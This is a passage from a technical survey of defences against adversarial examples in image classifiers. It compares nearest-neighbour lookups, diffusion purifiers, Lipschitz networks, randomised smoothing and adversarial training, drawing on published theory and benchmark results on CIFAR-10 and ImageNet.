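All these certificates are valid, although the two labels cannot both be right. Whether a certified label is correct depends on where the training points happened to be. Global smoothness does not remove this dependence, because it only limits how much a fixed model's output changes with its input.

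A network with fixed weights keeps its old boundary until it is retrained, whereas a lookup defence responds as soon as its reference set changes. With the original points, the Gaussian-weighted purifier with σ² = 0.25 maps an input of 0.5 to 0.96. With the B point at +3, it maps the same input to −0.999, so a classifier behind it with a fixed boundary at 0 switches from B to A without retraining.

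### What each defence consults at test time

Lookup defences cannot run without stored examples, but the number they need varies enormously. The WNLL layer averages the labels of its template images, so a class with no template image can never win. Wang and Osher give the number of random images needed, on average, before every one of N equally common classes has appeared:

N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

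If training images are drawn at random from equally common classes, a defender needs about 29 images on average to cover all 10 classes, 519 to cover 100 and 7,485 to cover 1,000. A defender who can choose the images by class needs only one per class. Covering every class is necessary but does not ensure good accuracy.

PeerNets average features instead of labels, so a missing class may do less harm. Svoboda and colleagues used 50 peers for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A tiny reference set was enough against universal perturbations, which are a weak attack. Doubling the CIFAR-10 peers to 100, with half as many random sets, changed accuracy under the strongest perturbation only from 70.01% to 70.11%.

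Generative purifiers use only their weights at test time, not the training examples. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) lists this among their advantages and describes diffusion-based purification as needing neither training nor access to the training data. That is true for a defender who can download a suitable diffusion model, but someone first had to train that model on images of the right kind. *OTAD* (2024) warns that an effective generative model can be hard to train on small datasets, such as measurements of gene activity in single cells. Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing do not use training examples at test time either.

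### Larger reference sets

The best evidence on the effect of reference set size comes from the web-scale search of Dubey and colleagues. They found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the database size, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The table gives their ImageNet results for four databases. The attacks they used were not designed to take the search into account.

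| Reference set | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Social media images with matching hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Random social media images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Expanding the database from the ImageNet training set to a billion images, about 9.6 doublings, adds 17.6 points in the grey-box test, or 1.8 points per doubling. At that rate, ten more points would require a database more than 40 times as large. This estimate is rough because the images come from different sources.

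Choosing relevant images also helps. At the same database size, images with hashtags that matched the ImageNet classes gave 1 to 4 points more than random ones, about as much as doubling the database once or twice. The billion matched images beat the 50 billion random ones, although Dubey and colleagues had to compress the larger database's features more heavily.

Much of this improvement reflects higher accuracy on clean images, which rose by 21 points between the smallest database and the billion matched images, more than grey-box accuracy did. The grey-box attack lowered accuracy by 18.5 points with the smallest database and by 21.9 with the billion images, so the larger database made the search a better classifier without reducing the damage from this attack. The loss from the black-box attack did shrink, from 15.9 points to 9.4. Neither test shows that a larger database helps against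 an attacker who targets the search, and the billion-image version failed against an attacker who had the same images.

### How many neighbours a robust vote needs

Where an input could have either of two labels, adding training data can make a single-neighbour classifier easier to attack. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that the same is true for any fixed number of neighbours, k.

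Suppose that 10% of the examples near a test image have the wrong label and that k = 5. About 0.9% of groups of five neighbours will then have a wrong majority, which hardly matters on random inputs. But an attacker needs to reach only one such group, and if the training set is so dense that the attacker can reach 1,000 separate groups of five within the allowed perturbation, about nine of them will have a wrong majority.

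The remedy is to let k grow with the training set, so that wrong majorities become too rare to find. For n training examples with d dimensions, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that it is enough for k to grow at least as fast as

√(d · n · log n)

The classifier then approaches the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label. If we ignore the constants, the formula gives about 23,000 neighbours for MNIST, which has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. For CIFAR-10, it gives about 41,000 of the 50,000 training images. With that many neighbours, most of the votes would come from images of other classes. The neighbourhood is a small part of the training set only if n is much larger than d · log n.

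Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri accept that this k is too large for practical use, and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough. Their negative result does not apply where only one label is possible, as for most clear photographs. A small k can be robust in those cases with enough data.

They also propose a way to keep k = 1 by removing training points. The method keeps points whose labels clearly agree with those of their surroundings, then removes as few of the others as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are more than a chosen distance apart. In their tests, this worked best when the data were dense. It beat the ordinary classifier at every attack size on a two-dimensional artificial dataset with 2,000 training points and on a set of 500 abalones described by seven measurements. On 2,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels each, it did slightly worse against small attacks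 and better against large ones.

The relevant dimension may be the number of directions in which the data vary, which is often far smaller than the number of pixels. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* cites a proof that links nearest-neighbour robustness to this intrinsic dimension. It also cites an argument that nearest-neighbour classifiers are naturally robust because the region closest to each training point extends at right angles to the data manifold, the direction that many attacks take.

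An MNIST experiment in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) appears to support the second argument. Perturbations of ε = 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78%. But pixel values range from 0 to 1, so perturbations this large let an attacker turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can be robust to that. The 78% is a sign that the attack was badly suited to nearest neighbours. An attack designed for nearest neighbours produced images that began to look like digits of the wrong class, which is better evidence that an attacker has to move along the manifold to fool this kind of classifier.

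### When a denoiser stops memorising

A generative purifier could depend on its training images as closely as a lookup defence does. If its network learned the best possible denoiser for a finite set of images, it would be a lookup defence stored in weights.

Whether this happens depends on the number of images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on small photographs of faces. The two denoisers in a pair had the same design but shared no training images. Each then generated an image from the same starting noise.

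With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own training set. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any in their training sets. At this size, the networks also denoised training images and new ones equally well.

In the example with two points, moving one point changed the answer. But a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces hardly differs from one trained on 100,000 other faces from the same source. This is an advantage over a lookup, which always depends on the particular examples it stores. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images in ten classes, falls between the two largest training-set sizes, and a denoiser may need more examples for varied photographs than for faces, so it is unclear how much a CIFAR-10 purifier memorises.

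The two networks may also agree because they make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers preserve wave-like patterns that follow the outlines and smooth areas of an image. This suits photographs, but the denoisers partly preserved such patterns even in artificial images where the best denoiser would remove them. The network's design therefore partly determines what a purifier keeps or removes, and an attack that follows the preserved patterns would probably survive better than one that does not.

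### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an accurate one. In their main model, the inputs have d coordinates and form two Gaussian clouds, centred at θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, but the noise in each coordinate is much larger, with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4).

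One labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier. The classifier uses the example as its weight vector w, with the sign reversed if the example comes from the second class, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x. This works because the small contributions of θ add up over all d coordinates, even though noise dominates each one.

An attacker can change every coordinate by ε, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|. The weights from one example are mostly noise, so apart from constants this sum is about d · d^(1/4), while the correct signal is only about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n. The signal then exceeds the attacker's effect if

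d > ε · d · d^(1/4) / √n, or n > ε² · √d

For a fixed ε, the number of examples therefore grows with √d. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so in this model ImageNet would need about seven times as many examples.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the n training examples, subtracts it from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples. With few examples, the estimate is small in every coordinate, so the change fits within the attacker's budget.

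This limit applies equally to nearest-neighbour lookups, learned purifiers and Lipschitz networks trained on the same examples. A purifier can avoid it only by using additional knowledge about the data.

In their second model, every coordinate of a clean input is exactly −1 or +1. If ε is below 1, replacing each coordinate of an attacked input with its sign restores the original, and one training example is again enough. The sign function can purify inputs without any training examples because its designer already knows where clean data lie. It is also far from smooth, since it jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.

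MNIST images are nearly black and white, so they roughly fit this model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, they needed significantly fewer training images to reach the same robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images lack this simple structure.

They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under attack required many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean images. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that clean accuracy levels off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack does. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all training images but on only 47% of test images.

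### Unlabelled and generated images

Part of the missing data does not need labels. A prediction fails under attack only if it is wrong on the clean image or changes within the budget, so

robust error ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for some δ within the budget )

The second probability does not involve the true label y. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar division to train for stability on unlabelled images, and reports better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its theory suggests that, with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier needs hardly more labels than learning an ordinary one.

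*RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise found that extra data reduces the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. But all its models that were highly robust at 8/255 still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for simple Gaussian and binary data, more training data can widen the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary models. This can happen even when both improve, if the ordinary model improves faster. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) considers only the robust model and concludes that more data can lower its clean error, raise it, or make it fall, rise and fall again. Both results concern accuracy on unaltered inputs, so they don't contradict the finding that more data improves robustness.

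For Lipschitz networks, the main evidence comes from adding generated images to the training set. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 8.5 points higher with generated images than without. The network trained on them was also larger, but that probably explains little of the difference. On ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many real training images, generated data added only 3.1 points for BRONet. This suggests that a shortage of data limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

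When a model is trained on generated images, its robustness depends partly on the generator. A generator that has learned the general appearance of each class can fill the space between real examples, but one that has memorised its training set adds nothing new. At test time, a diffusion purifier uses the same information that a smooth model gets from generated images during training. Researchers do not seem to have trained a purifier and a Lipschitz network on the same progressively smaller datasets, so we cannot tell which loses robustness faster.

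### Inputs unlike the training data

Smooth models and purifiers behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. With the original two training points, f(x) = x is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, so it certifies the input 10 as class B with a radius of 10. This certificate is valid even though the nearest training point is 9 away, but it is no reason to trust the label. A lookup defence can measure that distance and refuse to answer. A purifier without such a check moves the input toward familiar data, which may change what the input shows.

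Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that diffusion purifiers are especially prone to altering images unlike their training data. Classifiers are usually trained on images with randomly altered colours and angles, but diffusion models usually are not, because they would then generate unnatural pictures. A purifier may therefore alter an image of an oddly coloured cat that the classifier would have recognised.

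Chen and Lu designed MAEP, a purifying network that learns to rebuild clean images from attacked ones while parts of each image are hidden. To test how much purifiers depend on their training set, they recoloured ImageNet pictures to match the colours of 20 other photographs. Diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on these images as MAEP did.

Some of the purifiers were trained on a different dataset from the one used for testing. DISCO, the third purifier in the table, also learns from pairs of attacked and clean images. All attacks used ε = 8/255 and were computed without accounting for the purifier.

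| Test set and purifier | Same training data: clean | Same: attacked | Other training data: clean | Other: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.58% | 89.45% | 94.50% | 69.00% |
| CIFAR-10, DISCO | 89.26% | 85.33% | 89.78% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10, MAEP | 92.30% | 88.73% | 91.58% | 84.73% |
| CIFAR-100, DiffPure | 61.98% | 61.19% | 81.00% | 40.00% |
| CIFAR-100, DISCO | 69.78% | 76.91% | 72.50% | 69.22% |
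| CIFAR-100, MAEP | 73.67% | 76.22% | 75.37% | 68.75% |

DiffPure's accuracy under attack falls by more than 20 points when its diffusion model was trained on the other dataset, while its clean accuracy rises almost to the undefended classifier's 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 81.66% on CIFAR-100. Chen and Lu attribute the loss to poor generalisation, but if the purifier were pulling images toward the wrong dataset, clean accuracy should fall too. The mismatched purifier seems to have altered the images less and so removed less of the attack. DiffPure's scores are all whole or half percentages, so they may come from only a few hundred images.

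The smaller losses of DISCO and MAEP do not make them safer choices. When trained on CIFAR-100, both score higher on attacked CIFAR-100 images than on clean ones, probably because they have learned to reverse a familiar kind of attack. MAEP trained only on CIFAR-10 kept 70.62% accuracy on ImageNet pictures attacked at 4/255, close to the 73.94% it reached when trained on ImageNet. Such a purifier depends less on the images in its training set and more on the attacks used in training. These tests do not show how it would do against an attacker who differentiates through it.

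In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to be robust on images from several domains, then tested them on a domain left out of training. Both robustness under attack and certified robustness carried over to the new domain to some degree. How much carried over had little to do with how similar the domains looked by a standard measure of image similarity, so a defender cannot easily predict from appearance where certified accuracy will hold up.

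*RobustBench* also found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on altered versions of the dataset. This correlation is across models, so an individual model can still lose much of its robustness on altered data, as an adversarially trained network did on Zhang and colleagues' faded digits.

Adversarial training may also help with natural changes that involve no attacker. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares each model's accuracy on shifted images with the accuracy expected from its performance on ordinary images. Adversarially trained models exceeded that expectation by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one collection of video frames and 4.9 on another. They are usually less accurate on ordinary images, however, so they may still make more mistakes on shifted images than an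 undefended network.

These studies use different images, attacks and measures. No study seems to have tested a diffusion purifier and a certified network on the same shifted images against attackers who know each defence.

### Tampering and leaks

An attacker can target a lookup defence by altering the reference set, known as poisoning, instead of the input. Suppose someone adds a point at 0.4 with the label A to the original two training points. The input 0.5 is now 0.1 from the nearest A point and 0.5 from the B point, so the distance-based classifier labels it A with a certified radius of 0.2. A 1-Lipschitz model that gives every training point the widest possible margin makes the same mistake. In practice, a network trained on thousands of images may misclassify one odd example, while a single-neighbour lookup always gives that example's label to the inputs closest to it.

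The web-scale search is probably exposed to poisoning, because it collects public images by hashtag. The database stores the classifier's own predictions as labels, so an uploader cannot choose them directly but could add adversarial images that the classifier confidently mislabels. The search gives confident predictions more weight, so these images might change an answer even if they make up fewer than half of the 50 neighbours. Dubey and colleagues did not test such an attack.

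A lookup also makes the damage easier to repair. The defender can delete a bad image from the database and later answers won't use it, whereas removing its influence from a network may require retraining.

A leak of the reference set could expose private images, and the web-scale defence weakens as an attacker obtains more of the images it uses. A diffusion purifier can also leak its training images, even though it does not store them openly. In the experiments on faces, a model trained on 100 images can reproduce them almost exactly. Medical datasets are often small, so a hospital that shared a purifier trained on one could be sharing its patients' images.

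Adversarially trained networks can reveal their training images in another way. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues resisted attacks on about 97% of training images and 47% of test images. Someone with access to the network could attack an image and guess that it was in the training set if the attack failed, and that it was not if the attack succeeded. On an equal mix of training and test images, these guesses would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same test would work on a purifier or a Lipschitz network if it were much more robust on its training images than on new ones, but there are no comparable figures for either.

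## Comparing the defences under the same threat

On CIFAR-10, under attacks that may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the best adversarially trained network classifies about 74% of images correctly and DiffPure about 42%. LipNeXt, without extra training data, certifies about 73% of images, but only against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.141, which is less than a tenth of the largest ℓ2 change those attacks can make.

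The test sets also differ in size. Most attacks on diffusion purifiers are tested on about 500 images, while *RobustBench* scores CIFAR-10 networks on all 10,000 test images, which reduces the standard error from about two percentage points to less than half a point.

No *RobustBench* ranking covers both families fully, because the benchmark admits only defences that have usable gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation at test time. These rules exclude DiffPure and most other generative purifiers. The benchmark's maintainers argue that defences that break the rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof of robustness, as randomised smoothing does.

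Comparing one defence's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack can show that the certified defence is more robust, but not that it is less robust. Suppose defence A has a certified accuracy of 63% and defence B has an accuracy of 50% under an attack with the same norm and budget. A is more robust, because its accuracy under the worst attack is at least 63% and B's is at most 50%. If B's accuracy under the attack is 78% instead, either defence could be better.

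### The figures side by side

The tables group results by threat. Du and colleagues measured the DiffPure figures with exact gradients, and the adversarially trained networks come from *RobustBench*. The smoothing figures are for Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser. A dash marks a missing figure.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Clean | Threat | Accuracy under threat | Evidence | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
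| DiffPure | 93.33% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41.76% | Attack, 510 images | 50 runs of about 100 steps |
| Adversarial training, same classifier design | 92.44% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.31% | Attack, 10,000 images | One pass |
| Adversarial training, best listed | 93.68% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | Attack, 10,000 images | One pass |
| Lipschitz network | – | ℓ∞, 8/255 | – | – | One pass |
| Randomised smoothing | – | ℓ∞, 8/255 | – | – | Thousands of noisy copies |
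| DiffPure | 93.33% | ℓ2, 0.5 | 77.65% | Attack, 510 images | 50 runs of about 100 steps |
| Adversarial training, same classifier design | 95.16% | ℓ2, 0.5 | 83.68% | Attack, 10,000 images | One pass |
| Randomised smoothing | – | ℓ2, 0.5 | 63.0% | Certificate | Thousands of noisy copies |
| Lipschitz network, AOL | 71.6% | ℓ2, 0.424 | 49.0% | Certificate | One pass |

An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. The best certified accuracy from smoothing has already fallen to 46.6% at a radius of 1.0, and Lipschitz networks are usually tested only up to a radius of 0.424.

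DiffPure and the networks marked "same classifier design" all use WideResNet-28-10, so they offer the fairest comparison between purification and adversarial training. Both approaches use a diffusion model, DiffPure to clean test images and adversarial training to generate extra training images. Adversarial training is ahead by about 26 points against the ℓ∞ attack and 6 points against the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ∞ gap is far too large to be due to DiffPure's small test set. However, adversarial training needed a separate network for each norm, while DiffPure used the same setup against both attacks.

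At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure scores 77.65% and smoothing scores 63.0%, but only smoothing's figure is certified, so the difference does not show that DiffPure is more robust.

| ImageNet defence | Clean | Threat | Accuracy under threat | Evidence | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | – | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 22% | Attack, 100 images | About 4 seconds per run |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.02% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 34.96% | Attack, 5,000 images | One pass |
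| Adversarial training, best listed | 78.62% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | Attack, 5,000 images | One pass |
| Randomised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | ℓ2, 1.0 | 54.3% | Certificate | 10,000 noisy copies |
| Lipschitz network, LipNeXt | 41.0% | ℓ2, 1.0 | 22.4% | Certificate | One pass |

On ImageNet, adversarial training again beats DiffPure with the same classifier design, although DiffPure's result is only a rough estimate from 100 images. The two certified defences use the same norm and radius, so their figures can be compared directly. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt and is much more accurate on clean images, but it needs thousands of passes through two networks, and its certificates hold only with high probability. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows cannot be compared with each other, because an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.66/255 on images of this size.

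Diffusion purification can take much less compute than you would expect from the tables. *ADBM* tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. With a single denoising step, DiffPure kept 41.41% accuracy under attack and 91.80% on clean images. With the usual random sampler and 100 steps, it scored 45.83% and 90.49%, a gain of only about four points in robust accuracy.

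### How far adversarial training can scale

The CIFAR-10 network that scores 73.71% under attack comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It led the *RobustBench* model list as of May 2026, but the list contained no work published after 2024, so stronger networks may be missing. The best listed network from 2020 scores 65.87%, so the top score rose by about two points a year over four years. For ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, the leading network scores 84.97% under attack and 95.54% on clean images.

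Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfect generated images, the simplest formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images.

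The formulas were useful at practical sizes. They indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old record holder. For their own record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a larger network on 500 million images.

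Their estimate for reaching human performance is about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards. Their largest training runs used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. A small error in an exponent would change the estimate enormously. It also assumes today's training method and type of network. The shorter-range prediction, that more computation alone will bring only slow gains, is much safer.

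### Purifiers and the classifiers behind them

A purifier is worth its running time only if the whole system is more robust than the classifier alone. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested this for nine defences that run an iterative computation on each test input. Seven adjust the image, and two adjust features inside the network. Croce and colleagues designed an attack for each defence and compared the defended classifier's accuracy under attack with the accuracy of the same classifier without the defence.

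The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the seven purifiers at 8/255. Each purifier searches for a small change to the image that serves the goal in the first column.

| Goal of the purifier | Reported | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence in every class | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
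| Make altered copies get the same answer | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Follow a purifying step learned with the classifier | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Make a detector judge the image clean | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Make the features of altered copies agree | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Move toward more probable images | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the purifiers improved a classifier that was already robust. Three helped classifiers with little or no robustness, but the best of the three reached only 33.7% accuracy. Lee and Kim later measured 33.48% for the same purifier, so that figure seems reliable. They also tested DISCO, the purifier that learns from pairs of attacked and clean images. Its accuracy fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% under an attack that used direct gradients.

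Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the nine defences weaken the classifier. The evidence of harm is thin for the first purifier in the table. They tested it on three classifiers, and accuracy fell by two points on one and hardly changed on the other two. The 5.5-point drop for the purifier with a detector is more convincing.

The second purifier cannot correct a wrong answer, because it changes the image to make the classifier more confident in whatever it first predicted. High confidence everywhere does, however, flatten the loss, which hides the gradient from an attacker. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, not the gradient, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the purifier.

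Some of the inflated scores came from a default setting in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when its attack fails. Researchers often attack the classifier alone and then pass the resulting images to the purified system. AutoAttack often fails against a robust classifier, so most of the "attacked" images in such a test are clean. The purifier that makes features agree scored 67.0% under this method and 63.9% under a similar attack that always returned its strongest attempt.

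These tests did not include DiffPure, but Lee and Kim found that it weakens an adversarially trained classifier, which fits the same pattern. The case for purification is therefore strongest when a defender cannot retrain the classifier, for example because another company supplies it. A defender who can train a robust classifier has little reason to add any of these purifiers.

### Attacks unseen in training

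Supporters of purification argue that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training, whereas a diffusion model learns from clean images, so it should handle any attack. In early tests by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure did far better than a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, under both an ℓ2 attack and one that shifts pixels.

Both sides of that comparison are now out of date. The attacks on DiffPure used unreliable gradients, and the adversarially trained network scored only 49.0% even under the ℓ∞ attack it had trained for. Later tests with better attacks confirmed part of the claim: DiffPure comes within about six points of a network trained specifically for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. However, that attack size is small, and smooth, low-frequency changes reduced an updated DiffPure's accuracy to 0% in a test with 64 images.

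*ADBM* also reports much better robustness than adversarial training against unseen attacks. Training on attacks gives its purifier an average gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model learns to recover the clean image from an attacked copy with added noise. The purifier may still generalise better than adversarial training, but its results are not evidence for purifiers trained without attacks.

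Adversarial training can also generalise to new norms. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks and had them start processing each image with convolutions instead of simply cutting it into patches. The design change improved robustness against ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more against unseen ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). Some of the weakness against unseen attacks therefore comes from the network's design.

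The benefits of adversarial training are less predictable for changes not bounded by a norm. *RobustBench* reports that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But across a wider set of corruptions, such as noise and blur, one network trained against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary one.

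A certificate applies only within its own norm and radius, and even tiny movements in an image can fall outside it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels from one extreme to the other in all three colour channels. This change has an ℓ2 length of √96, or about 9.8, which is more than 20 times the largest radius usually used to test Lipschitz networks, yet a person would hardly notice it. The Shadow Attack exploits the same limitation.

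### Errors from too much invariance

Making the certified radius larger does not solve this problem, because some small changes should alter the answer. Suppose that an ℓ2 change of 2 turns a handwritten 4 into a 9 by closing its top. A classifier with a certified radius of 2.5 around the original must still answer "4", so its certificate is valid but guarantees a mistake. In separate work from 2020, Tramèr and others call this excessive invariance, the opposite of the excessive sensitivity behind ordinary adversarial examples. A purifier makes the same mistake if it changes the new 9 back into a 4.

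Both kinds of error may already occur at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. The three people were right about 64% of the time. Using all four sets of answers, the team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. Some had become unclear, but 39% of the 727 appeared to show an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

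If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit of about 90% that the scaling formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that attacks within 8/255 can change what an image shows. But the study is small, and the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean originals, so the attack did not cause all their errors.

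Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Correcting other defences' scores in this way would require a separate human check for each. Attacks made against robust networks fool people more easily, so the same test image might remain recognisable after an attack on a purifier.

The study also limits what we can conclude from the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes. They compared existing photographs, but an attacker can create a new image between two of them. If people see a different object in a new image within 8/255 of the original photograph, a classifier that never changes its answer within that distance will misclassify the new image.
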